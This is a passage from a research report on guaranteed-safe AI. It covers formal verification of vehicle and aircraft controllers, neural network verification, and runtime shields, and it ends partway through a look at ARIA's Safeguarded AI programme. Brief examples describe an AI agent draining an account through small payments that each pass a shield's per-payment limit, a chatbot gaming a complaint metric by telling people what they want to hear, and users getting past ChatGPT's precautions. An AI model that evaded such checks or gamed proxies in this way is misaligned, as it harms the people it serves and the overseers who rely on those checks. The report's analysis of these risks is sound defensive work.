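The survey's respondents had built careers on these methods, and many of them teach, so they may find it easier to blame a lack of training than a lack of usefulness. The survey would also have missed managers who tried formal methods and gave up, because it invited experts.

Gleirscher and Marmsoler's respondents ranked scalability as the toughest obstacle and skills second. Those who had applied formal methods in practice worried more about scalability, while those without practical experience worried more about skills. This suggests that companies need training to start using the methods, and that the size of their systems then stops them. Training is a bigger problem for hybrid systems, because a proof requires knowledge of both control theory and logic, and few degree courses teach the two together.

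The surveys differ on how hard it is to keep proofs up to date. Gleirscher and Marmsoler's respondents rated it the easiest of the listed problems, while *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) calls it a major barrier without a mature solution. The 2025 paper is based on interviews with 30 people who prove programs correct, whereas the earlier survey also included users of more automatic methods. Among its respondents, users of theorem provers were one of the groups that most often found maintenance tough. Hybrid-systems proofs in dL are done by theorem proving, so the later result is the better guide to them.

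Engineers also have to understand the output of verification tools. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023) reports that automotive engineers at Bosch found this output hard to interpret, although most of them thought formal methods could make systems safer.

### Diagrams that no prover can read

Engineers in the car and aerospace industries usually model a system in Simulink, a program where they draw blocks and connect them with lines. One block might add two signals, and another might turn an acceleration into a speed. The engineer can run the diagram as a simulation within minutes. *Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations in Simulink* (Nejati, Gaaloul and colleagues, 2019) cites figures indicating that more than 60% of engineers who simulate cyber-physical systems use Simulink.

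Simulink has no official formal semantics (a mathematical definition of what each diagram means). In practice, a diagram means whatever the simulator computes, which can depend on settings such as the time step. Before proving anything about a diagram, someone has to decide what it was supposed to mean and translate it into logic.

Lookup tables make the translation much larger. Suppose a table gives an engine's torque at 20 speeds and 20 throttle positions, and the software interpolates between them. The table divides the engine's operating range into 19 × 19 = 361 rectangles, each with its own formula. A second table of the same size with different inputs can raise the number of combinations to 361 × 361 = 130,321, compared with two cases for the car in the hand proof, although a tool can rule out many of them.

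Nejati and colleagues worked with eleven Simulink models that a large aerospace and defence company uses to assess vendors' tools. Some contain trigonometric or exponential functions, which many solvers cannot handle exactly. Industrial models can also contain third-party code that a translator cannot read. Even a model that only computes rotations has 834 elementary blocks. *SMT-Based Model Checking of Industrial Simulink Models* (2022) reports that a solver's running times "blew up" on industrial models passed to it directly.

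Only two of the eleven models, an autopilot and a pair of connected liquid tanks, are complete systems that include the plant. The others are components, such as a speed regulator without the plant it regulates. An engineer verifying one of these components is checking only software and doesn't need a hybrid proof, which covers how the software and the plant behave together.

Tools that do handle continuous motion tend to restrict the equations that describe it. Hybrid model checkers commonly accept only linear equations or closely related ones, according to *Evaluating Model Checking Approaches to Verify Stability of Control Systems in Simulink* (2015). Newer tools accept more kinds of equations, but only for small models. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) published a simple model of a self-driving car whose equations were not supported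 by any automatic verification tool they knew of. They also wrote that the gap between such tools and industrial models was growing.

### What the standards give credit for

Aviation regulators accept software developed under DO-178C, a 2011 standard. It sorts software by how severe its failure would be and sets objectives for each level, such as showing that the code meets its requirements. At the highest level, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can independently affect the outcome.

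A supplement called DO-333 lets a company meet some of these objectives by formal analysis instead of reviews or tests. The company must show that the method is sound, justify every assumption, and still run some tests on the real computer. Airbus had replaced unit tests with proofs for part of the A380's software before the supplement existed.

So the standard permits proof, but it gives credit for proofs about code. Other engineers set the requirements at an earlier stage, deciding, for example, how late an aircraft may start to brake. A hybrid proof mostly shows that such a requirement is right. A company could use one at that stage, but it would still have to run all the software tests, which are a large part of the cost.

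Railway software in Europe has long followed EN 50128, which the newer EN 50716 replaces. For the two highest safety levels, EN 50128 "highly recommends" formal methods, including formal proof, but a supplier can use other techniques if it explains why. Gleirscher and Marmsoler conclude that no safety standard of this kind strictly requires formal methods, even at the highest levels. Respondents to their survey said regulators had been only a minor reason to use formal methods, well behind personal interest.

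A company that relies on a tool in place of a test must also qualify the tool, which means documenting what it does and showing that it works. Vendors of commercial tools sell material to help with this. Most hybrid provers come from universities, and nobody has a business reason to prepare such material for them. An assessor of KeYmaera X would have to consider the outside solvers it uses as well as its small kernel.

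Almost all of the experts thought formal methods could make certification easier, yet nearly half listed poor integration with certification as a barrier to adoption. One complained that regulators often assess the quality of the process instead of the product.

### Searching for a failure instead

Falsification, which engineers used on insulin controllers, searches automatically for failures and avoids most of these problems. It only needs to run the model, so it works even if the diagram has no formal meaning or contains a supplier's sealed code.

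The search needs a score for how close each run came to failing. For the car, this could be the smallest distance to the barrier. If the first simulated run ends 3 metres short, an optimizer changes the starting speed, the load and the slope, keeps the changes that reduce the distance, and tries again. If the score falls below zero, the car has hit the barrier, and the engineer has a specific failure to replay and fix, which a stalled proof often doesn't provide.

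Falsification can be fast. In *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) ran the falsification tool S-TaLiRo on a laptop against a model of a steam condenser with a traditional controller. The tool found a violation in all 30 attempts, after 0.2 seconds on average.

When they replaced the controller with neural networks, the tool succeeded in 24 to 29 of the 30 attempts and needed about 74 seconds. Across three systems with eight requirements, it found violations of seven with the traditional controllers and five with the neural ones. (A table in the same paper gives eight and six.) Yusuf and Gaaloul interpret this as a sign that neural controllers are harder to check, but the neural controllers may instead have met the requirements for which the tool found no violation. A proof that they met those requirements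 would settle the question, which a search that finds no violation cannot do.

Nejati and colleagues conclude that searching and proving complement each other. Independent comparisons of verification tools are hard to find, partly because the licence for Simulink's own tool forbids publishing results that compare it with other tools.

### Why the proofs spread in rail

Rail suppliers faced many of the same obstacles when they adopted the B method. Their situation differed from that of the hybrid proofs in ways that affect the return on the work:

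| | Metro software in B | Freight-train controllers | ACAS X safe regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the proof | RATP, the customer | The US rail regulator, as research | The FAA, as research |
| What it replaced | Unit tests | Nothing | Nothing |
| How often the product changed | Suppliers adapt a core product to each line | No product yet | Developers revised the table after the comparison |

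The second row probably matters most. The Line 14 project recovered part of the cost of its proof immediately by dropping unit tests. A hybrid proof about freight trains doesn't remove the need for braking tests, because someone still has to show that the model matches real brakes.

Reuse also helped the rail suppliers. If a proof takes ten person-years and the same software runs on 100 lines, that is about five weeks of work per line. Carmakers sell millions of copies of the same software, which should make proof even more attractive to them, but they change the software more often. A metro line may run on the same version for years, while a carmaker may send out an update every few months and have to redo part of the proof each time. Four of the 29 people whose interviews Brugger and colleagues analysed said that proof suits code that doesn't change much.

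### Perhaps industry is right

Low adoption may also mean that verification adds little safety. Garavel and colleagues asked experts whether people can design trustworthy systems without formal methods, and 37.7% answered "definitely" or "probably". Fifteen comments gave examples of systems that people trust anyway, such as aeroplanes. Sixteen named alternatives, including testing, simulation and redundancy. Some of Brugger's interviewees, who verify programs themselves, doubted that verification is worth the cost, and one called it "ridiculously expensive".

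The accidents described earlier fit this view, since a correct proof about motion would not have prevented most of them. A company with a limited safety budget might reasonably spend it on sensors, data and procedures first.

Testing and redundancy have limits, though. Regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous operation. Redundancy protects against a computer that breaks, but if three computers use the same mistaken braking rule, all three will brake too late.

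Industry can often rely on experience with earlier systems instead of formal methods. One expert in Garavel's survey wrote that some military systems do "surprisingly well" without them, but that almost all of these systems are variants of ones already in use. The expert thought a brand-new system would be very challenging to assure without formal methods.

### What would this mean for AI developers?

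Each explanation leads to a different expectation about whether AI companies will adopt guaranteed-safe AI.

If unreadable models are the main obstacle, AI developers are worse off than carmakers. A Simulink diagram at least describes the plant, and somebody can translate it with enough effort, but no such diagram exists for a general AI system's effects on people and markets. Developers would then prove properties of the software around the AI system, such as who can access which data, as Amazon already does for its cloud.

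If a shortage of skilled people is the main obstacle, adoption should rise soon, because language models can now write proofs that took experts days. This explanation is the easiest to test, and testing it doesn't require AI companies. Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers should start to use hybrid-systems proofs within a few years. If they don't, the labor of writing proofs was not the main obstacle.

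An early hint comes from zero-knowledge proof software, which lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026) surveyed developers and auditors of this software, who still named integration, support for too few programming languages and the effort of writing specifications as barriers. The paper concludes that AI makes proofs easier to produce but does not ensure that specifications capture what people want. It adds that the products change so quickly that proofs must be easy to redo after every change. AI developers would also need proofs that are easy to redo, since they release new versions often.

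If the certification explanation is right, adoption depends mainly on regulation. Companies would adopt proof if it let them skip an expensive step that regulators otherwise require, as unit proofs did for Airbus. A rule that only permits or recommends proof would probably have little effect on its own.

Falsification has a close counterpart in AI, where developers hire testers to provoke bad behaviour and use other models to search for it automatically. These searches work even when nobody can interpret the system's internals, and they produce examples that developers can train against. If this explanation is right, AI companies will keep relying on these searches as long as they find failures faster than anyone could write a specification.

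If industry has avoided hybrid proofs because testing and redundancy already work well, its record is weak evidence of how useful proofs would be for AI. Copies of one AI model share the same flaws, so running several adds less protection than it seems to. A new model can also do things its predecessor could not, so experience with the old model is weaker evidence about the new one. In that case proof would be more useful for AI than it was for cars, although this would not make it easier to obtain.

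## Can the controller be a learned network?

A neural network has thousands to billions of weights, and nobody can read a braking rule from them. Engineers who want a guarantee can verify the network directly, verify it against conditions taken from an existing safety proof, or leave it unverified and check each action before it takes effect.

### How a solver treats a network

Most networks that researchers verify consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so it is linear in each of the two cases. Once a solver fixes the case for every unit, the whole network becomes a single linear function, which is easy to analyse. But a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

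Solvers avoid most of these combinations by computing bounds. Suppose a network takes one input x between −1 and 1 and outputs the sum of two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Each unit outputs at most 1, so a crude upper bound on the sum is 2. If the solver splits the problem at x = 0, one unit is zero in each half, and the sum is at most 1. Bounding each unit with a straight line gives the same answer without a split, because max(0, x) is at most (x + 1)/2, max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2, and the two lines add up to 1.

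The best tools compute such lines layer by layer on graphics processors and split a unit into its two cases only when the lines are too loose to settle the question.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard test case for these solvers comes from ACAS Xu, the variant of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, which tells the aircraft to turn instead of climb or descend. Its lookup table was so large that researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate it in a thousandth of the space. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds, and scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or no action.

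In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues built a solver called Reluplex and used it to check ten properties of these networks. One property requires the network to command a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

Progress since then has been large. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 186 combinations of these properties and networks, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools settled all 186, proving 139 and finding a violation in the other 47.

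| Network | Parameters | Question | Settled by α,β-CROWN, the overall winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Does the network break a rule anywhere in a region of encounters? | 186 of 186 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Can tiny changes to an image change its label? | 123 of 200 |
| Two classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Can small changes to an image change its label? | 160 of 200 |
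| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Can changes to one or more pixels change the label? | 18 of 18 |

Difficulty depends heavily on how much of the input space a question covers and on what the network computes, and the largest network in the table was not the hardest. Each image question covers a small neighbourhood of one picture. Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, also contain operations that don't split into linear cases, and the two in the competition are tiny compared with a language model.

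A solver's answer is also less trustworthy than a proof in KeYmaera X, where a small kernel checks every step. Eight of the thirteen competing tools gave at least one answer that the organizers scored as wrong, and the winner gave one. Another tool, ACT, gave ten wrong answers on two benchmarks. It also reported proofs for all 200 questions on a transformer benchmark, where a false proof would rarely be detected because the designers had removed most of the questions with known counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no wrong answers, although its developers had an AI coding agent write it in two months. In the long term, the organizers want to require proofs that an independent program can check.

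### Correct advice and a collision

Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice, but a collision results from a series of decisions and how the aircraft moves in between. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) therefore analysed the networks together with a plant model.

They rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the network. This leaves a finite list of possible inputs, so a computer can run the network on each one, however complicated the network is. They started from the collisions, defined as a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet at the same altitude, and worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states in which the network would have given the advice that leads to the collision. If such a path reaches back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system first becomes active,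 the rounded system can steer an aircraft from a legitimate start into a collision.

Bak and Tran found such paths, then made the grid finer until they found cases in which the original networks, without rounding, also caused a collision. Their assumptions favoured the networks, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that responds instantly and turns ideally, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A system that fails under these conditions can't be safe in general, although the networks were an early prototype, not a product in service.

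With tighter limits on the equipped aircraft's speed, Bak and Tran could prove the rounded system safe. The analysis checks for collisions only once a second, however, so the proof doesn't rule out collisions between checks. Two aircraft approaching head-on at the model's maximum speeds close 2,400 feet each second, so they could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone undetected. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets of states would cover these gaps. The collisions they found don't depend on how often the analysis checks.

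### Conditions taken from a safety proof

Another approach starts with a dL proof about the car's physics that leaves out the network. The proof shows that any controller is safe if it brakes whenever the test χ fails. An engineer then only has to show that the network is such a controller. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) turns this idea into a method called VerSAILLE.

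It combines two formulas from the dL proof: the loop invariant and the controller monitor, which ModelPlex derives from the model. If g is the network and s is the state it sees, the condition is

invariant(s) → monitor(s, g(s))  for every state s

For the car, this means that in every state from which it can still stop, the network must choose an acceleration that the proof allows. At 20 m/s and 42 metres from the barrier, it must brake, because accelerating is allowed only if the barrier is at least 42.8 metres away. States that violate the invariant don't matter, since a car that starts in a permitted state never reaches them. If a solver finds no state that breaks the condition, the car with the network in control is safe for unlimited time. The solver doesn't have to handle the differential equations, because the dL proof already covers them.

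The condition contains squares, such as v² in the stopping distance, and standard network solvers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and his co-authors built a second method, Mosaic, to handle such conditions. It encloses each curve between straight pieces, divides the problem into linear queries and passes them to an existing solver. The straight pieces can cause false alarms, so a counterexample may not be real. In a small region around the counterexample, the network is one linear function, so Mosaic can check the exact curved condition there with no more variables than the network has inputs. Mosaic also groups the queries so that the solver doesn't explore the same inputs repeatedly. For the aircraft case, plain rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, and Mosaic produced about 19,000.

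The aircraft case used networks for vertical advice, with 270 ReLUs each, and the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved for ACAS X. Teuber and colleagues checked every encounter within set limits in which the intruder flies level, and treated each previous advisory separately:

| Previous advisory | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Proved safe | 21 minutes |
| Do not descend | Proved safe | 17 minutes |
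| Each of the six advisories to climb or descend at 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute | Unsafe, with 5,259 to 49,428 regions of counterexamples | 3.7 to 5.5 hours |

In one unsafe encounter, the pilot has been advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then advises a descent at that rate, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. When the researchers let the intruder climb or descend, they also found counterexamples for the two advisories that had passed. The proofs don't cover the network's decisions to give no advice.

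The six failures came from real faults in the networks, and the method listed all of those faults within the limits it searched. Developers could use the list to retrain the networks or to decide where a fallback controller should take over. Teuber and his co-authors say their main obstacle to further case studies is a shortage of networks that are safe for unlimited time. Size is a limit too. Their 270-unit networks were the largest they had verified over a whole input space, whereas checks around single images have reached hundreds of thousands of units.

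Testing can easily miss this kind of fault. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in random wind, and it performed very well on average. Verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because certain unlikely gusts made it fail.

Genin, Papusha and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, found something similar in a much smaller network, with two layers of 16 units, trained to avoid an intruder that tries to collide. They divided the states into 23.2 million cells and picked out the 185,000 in which the right action still prevents a collision and a wrong one may not. They could prove the network safe in only 21,400 of these (about 12%) and found a counterexample in over 90% of the rest. Some of these counterexamples may be false alarms because the boundaries of the safe region were approximate.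 Only 9.9% of randomly sampled flights entered any of the 185,000 cells, so the other flights could not have revealed a wrong choice there.

### Checking each action instead

A shield uses a check like the controller monitor to block a learning system's unsafe actions. The network can be any size because nobody has to analyse it.

Fulton and Platzer published a version of shielding for dL in 2018, for reinforcement learning. A shield is especially useful in reinforcement learning because the learner would otherwise sometimes crash while trying out actions. Their method lets the learner explore freely among the actions that the controller monitor allows. They proved that the safety theorem then holds during and after training, as long as the observations fit the model. They tried the method on a simple model of cruise control.

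When conditions differ from the model, restricting the learner to the actions the model permits can make things worse. For example, a shield built on a model without steering would make the car with weak brakes keep braking in a straight line, even if it could steer around the barrier. So when the plant monitor detects a mismatch, Fulton and Platzer let the learner try other actions and reward it for returning to states that the model describes. This may work well, but there is no proof that it is safe.

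"Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning" (2019) extends the method to several candidate models. The shield allows only actions that are safe in every model that still fits the observations. Suppose the computer knows only that the car's brakes deliver either 4 or 5 m/s². At 20 m/s, the shield lets the car accelerate only if it has at least 53.0 metres to go, the distance needed with the weaker brakes. Once the car has braked and the computer has measured 5 m/s², the shield discards the other model and 42.8 metres is enough. If the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², both models are wrong and the guarantee fails.

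Like the Simplex arrangement, a shield leaves the main controller unverified, but it can act on each choice a learner makes while it is still learning. Of the methods for learned controllers, shielding is the closest to guaranteed-safe AI, whose definition doesn't depend on how developers produced the AI system. If developers retrain a network, they have to repeat any proof about its weights, but the shield's theorem still holds because it doesn't depend on them.

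### What a shield needs

The car's shield checks one number, the requested acceleration. It can do this because the model predicts how that acceleration will change the car's position and speed.

An AI agent's actions can be much harder to check. Suppose an agent makes payments for a company through a form with two fields, the recipient and the amount. A shield can check that the recipient is on a list and the amount is below a limit. But a limit of $1,000 per payment doesn't stop the agent from emptying the account in many small payments. As with the car, the shield has to check a condition that every permitted action preserves, for example that the balance after the payment still covers the wages due that month.

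If the agent can also run any program it writes on the company's computers, a single action could be hundreds of lines of code, and no algorithm can predict what every such program will do. A shield would have to reject the programs it can't analyse, which might be most of them, or confine them so that their effects don't matter. Giving agents a small set of well-defined actions makes shields possible, but removes some of the flexibility that makes the agents useful.

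The model is the harder requirement to meet. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, argues that shields and similar methods either need an accurate explicit model of what matters for safety, need full knowledge of the dynamics, or don't scale to large problems. In his example, a warehouse delivery robot has learned its routes in the main corridor. Its world model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, because the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. He wants the verifier to mark such a route as uncertified, but the paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't present a working system.

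### Foundation models in control loops

Engineers are already adding foundation models to vehicles and drones to interpret camera images or plan routes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that these models produce structured descriptions, such as a list of objects with positions, times and degrees of uncertainty, rather than control the machine directly. Engineers could then prove, for instance, that the planner never treats "unknown" as "empty road", an error like the one that caused the Washington Metro's control system to miss a train.

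The description itself can still be wrong, and no proof about the planner will reveal the error. The agenda relies on tests to check the description and to decide how uncertain a reading must be before a verified backup controller takes over. It acknowledges that thresholds found this way aren't formal guarantees.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) shows how tests and proofs can support one conclusion. Its example is a car with automatic emergency braking and three distance sensors. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy in clear air. The third sensor, a camera with a learned model, has no guarantee. The software uses the median of the three readings.

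When both guarantees apply, the camera can't push the median outside the guaranteed error, because the median of the three readings always lies between the radar's and the laser's. If the true distance is 40 metres and the radar and laser are each within half a metre of it, the median is between 39.5 and 40.5 metres whatever the camera reports. Users can prove this kind of argument in Lean and use their simulated tests for conditions the guarantees don't cover, such as fog or a motorcycle ahead.

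Combining guarantees with testing can considerably reduce the number of test runs needed. Suppose the guarantees apply in 80% of cases. If tests show that the system fails in at most 1% of the others, it fails in at most 0.2% overall. Showing the 1% limit with 95% confidence takes about 300 independent runs without a failure, while showing the 0.2% limit by testing the whole system takes about 1,500. For both a simplified braking system and a drone, Vin and colleagues report stronger guarantees than whole-system testing gave with the same amount of computation. Their result depends on the manufacturers' claims and on how well the simulated traffic and weather match real roads.

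For language, verification has worked only on small filters so far. One of the competition's benchmarks contains two classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. One recognizes when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human, and the other recognizes medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The property to verify is that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases. The winning tool proved this in 418 of the 1,080 cases and found a violation in the other 662. A violation may be a point that corresponds to no real sentence, and a proof doesn't cover a paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the box.

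## Where do advocates and critics of guaranteed-safe AI say the comparison holds or breaks?

A proof that a small filter recognizes medical questions falls far short of proving that a chatbot's medical advice does no harm. Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI argue that engineering shows the standard AI systems should meet and how developers might meet it, but they don't claim that anyone can prove a chatbot's advice harmless today.

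### The argument from engineering

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, which must meet strict safety rules. They expect that some AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical, and conclude that their developers should have to meet standards at least as strict. They don't think testing alone can show that a system meets them. Testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, for example, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

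Advocates also point to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the rate is now below 0.4% per decade. Advocates credit this improvement to a deeper theoretical understanding of civil engineering, though better steel and regular inspection presumably helped too.

These precedents are better evidence for strict standards than for formal proof. Bridge engineers calculate loads from a model and add a safety margin, usually without a machine-checked proof. Aviation regulators have certified airliners without hybrid-systems proofs.

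The advocates are more convincing when they say that controller designers routinely write specifications. The main safety properties of the car, the train and the collision avoidance system each fit on one line. The advocates add that any safety method rests on assumptions, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

Advocates also expect guarantees to take less work over time. A developer has to repeat thorough tests for every new AI system, but can reuse a specification and the tools for checking it. Rail suppliers benefited from this kind of reuse, but much of their software stayed the same from line to line. An AI developer who gives a new model access to more tools also has to extend the world model to cover what those tools can do.

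### Eight applications

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch eight applications, from translating code to stabilizing the climate. They differ widely on three features that made trains easier to verify:

| Application | Bounded operating domain? | Measurable unsafe state? | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating code from C to Rust | Yes, the permitted inputs | Yes, the two programs behave differently | Keep the C program |
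| Managing a computing centre | Mostly, the operator owns the machines | Yes, an unauthorized program is running | Pause the program |
| Replacing old software with verified software | Mostly | Only if someone knows what the old software was meant to do | Keep the old software |
| Self-driving vehicle | Partly, a list of scenarios | Yes for a collision, less so for inappropriate driving | A simpler backup system |
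| Household robot | Partly, homes and people vary | Yes for speed and force, no for harm in general | Stop, unless it is supporting someone |
| Screening DNA orders | Yes for a fixed list of sequences, no for unknown ones | Yes for a match with the list, no for what a new sequence could do | Refuse the order |
| Medical diagnosis and advice | No, it covers the human body and its environment | Often only later | Refer the patient to a doctor |
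| Stabilizing the climate | No | Yes for temperature, no for the health of an ecosystem | None that is clearly safe |

The answers in the table are judgements. The paper names a backup system only for the vehicle.

Code translation fits the engineering pattern best, although it involves no physics. The original program largely serves as the specification, and a failed proof does little harm because the original still works. Replacing old software is harder because the new version should not copy the old one's bugs. If a billing program rounds every price down, someone has to decide whether that was intended.

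The climate example fails on all three points. If an AI system cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, stopping suddenly would be the obvious fallback, but it might be dangerous too because temperatures could rebound quickly.

### Why distance is easier to define than harm

The ACAS X proofs define a near mid-air collision by two distances between aircraft, one horizontal and one vertical. The exact limits are a convention, but once people have agreed on them, an instrument can check from the positions of two aircraft at any moment whether they are closer than the limits allow. The answer doesn't depend on who is on board or what happens next.

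Now suppose the rule is that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. "Take two paracetamol tablets" is good advice for most adults with a headache but dangerous for someone who has already taken the daily maximum of eight. The words are the same, so a verifier that checks only the chatbot's output can't distinguish the two cases. It needs a world model that includes the patient, what they have already taken, and whether they will follow the advice.

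Dalrymple and colleagues give this example of harmful advice themselves and add that people disagree about what counts as harm. They consider requiring only that the AI system never give advice it believes to be harmful. Verifying this would take a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network, which is difficult. The guarantee would also be weaker, because a system that wrongly believes its advice is safe would pass.

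They do offer a formal definition of harm as a starting point. It uses a causal model in which each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the modeller also sets a default utility, meaning what is normal in that situation. An action causes harm if two conditions hold:

- The utility of the outcome is below the default.
- A different action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose that, for the patient who has already taken eight tablets, liver damage has a utility of 0.1, a lasting headache has a utility of 0.8, and the default utility is 0.8. Advising two more tablets leads to 0.1, below the default, and advising against them would have led to 0.8, so advising two more is harmful under this definition.

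However, the result depends on the default. If someone describes the symptoms of a heart attack and the chatbot doesn't reply, the person ends up at 0.1, whereas advice to call an ambulance would have led to 0.9. The chatbot caused harm if the default is what a competent nurse would achieve, but not if the default is what happens when the chatbot does nothing, because the outcome then equals the default. Ammann gives an example of the second kind, a specification that limits the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. That is a sensible rule for a system that should not make things worse, but it would never count a failure to respond as harm, even when the system should have responded.

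### Three ways around the problem

Advocates can avoid defining harm in general by choosing narrow tasks. A program that advises only on paracetamol could follow the rule that the doses it recommends, plus what the patient has already taken, must never exceed the daily maximum. That rule is as precise as the one for aircraft, but it relies on the patient to report earlier doses correctly.

A safety specification can also use a stand-in for harm that is easier to measure. Aviation already does this with the "well clear" formula for unmanned aircraft. But Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in can fail once a system optimizes for it. A medical chatbot required to keep complaints below 1%, for example, could do so by telling people what they want to hear.

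A conservative stand-in avoids some of this by being stricter than necessary. The paper mentions requiring that an AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world. A system that met a strong enough version of this requirement would probably be safe, but it might also be useless, like a car that always drives as if the road were icy.

The third option is to specify the whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can write a formula for which camera images contain a pedestrian, but it is easy to write one requiring that the car not hit a pedestrian. This works for vehicles because the final result is easier to measure than the intermediate step. For medical advice the final result is harder to measure, since a chatbot's sentence is easy to record but its effect on the patient is not.

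Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety face the same difficulty, because developers need some formal statement of what a system should optimize. This is true of training but less so of testing, where a doctor can recognize that a chatbot's answer is dangerous without a definition that covers every case. They also suggest letting AI systems propose specifications and find cases where two candidates disagree, which people could then judge one at a time, as the doctor does.

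### Hatfield-Dodds's objection

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool with around a million users that automatically searches for inputs that break a program. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of methods, but thinks its advocates claim too much for it. He gives his own views, not his employer's.

One of his complaints is that verification tools cannot handle model weights. Even a small language model has a few billion of them, and he says a proof that treats rounded numbers as exact would be irrelevant. This is a strong objection to proofs about a network's internals, but a weaker one to guaranteed-safe AI, because the verifier can check each output without analysing the network, as a shield does.

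His main objection is that a world model only moves the safety problem. He would rather people did threat modelling directly, by listing what could go wrong and asking why each item would or wouldn't be a problem.

His example is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for DNA synthesis machines. As he reads it, the machines would have to prove that a sequence is safe for humans, which he compares to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro later described a machine that only checks for an authorized signature, which avoids this objection. The objection still applies to the DNA application in the 2024 paper, because that application asks an AI system to verify that a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a limit, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

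The objection applies to ordinary engineering too. The car's proof only replaced the question of whether the car stops on a real road with the question of whether its brakes are strong enough. That helped because the second question is easier, and an engineer can answer it on a test track. For a world model of markets or human health, the new question may be just as hard as the original, and then Hatfield-Dodds is right that the proof has gained little.

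Threat modelling and proof find different mistakes, and nobody seems to have compared how many each finds for the same effort. Threat modelling includes asking what happens if a track circuit misses a train, a question that addresses the Washington Metro collision as a braking proof does not. But people who list threats can forget some. Platzer and Quesel found conditions missing from the ETCS specification because their proof failed without them.

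Hatfield-Dodds also discusses using AI to write verified software instead of building general AI systems. He broadly favours such software but doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety. He argues that explicit programs won't match machine learning at what it does best, and that someone can turn an AI tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers.

### Why Safeguarded AI changed its plan

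Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple originally directed. Its first plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's outputs before anyone acts on them. It named energy, transport, telecommunications and healthcare as areas for demonstrations.

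The plan included machine learning research to build the AI side of the gatekeeper. ARIA (2025) offered up to five teams a share of £1 million to prepare proposals, with a single £18 million grant to follow. It stopped the selection in November 2025, soon after applications for the large grant closed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general AI companies would soon produce many of the needed abilities anyway, and that he would probably not have picked any of the applicants.

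By June 2026 Ammann's programme had also cancelled its second call for cyber-physical applications, again citing the pace of AI progress. The demonstrations were supposed to offer a safer alternative to selling access to powerful AI through a general chat interface. The original plan had allowed for the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, but they had.

Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. In her May 2026 thesis, she redirects the £18 million to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs, with cybersecurity as the first application. Another reason she gives for the change is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

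ARIA cancelled the second call while projects from the first were still running, so it did not base the decision on their final results. It let those projects finish, and Ammann still plans to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. None of this is a finding against the cyber-physical approach, but the change suggests that physical applications are slower. Dalrymple preferred software partly because feedback comes much faster in information technology, and he expected AI to change society sooner than he had thought.

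The new plan is close to the one use of verification that Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports. But it does not resolve the risks he said would remain from general AI systems that nobody has replaced with verified software.

### What the first projects produced

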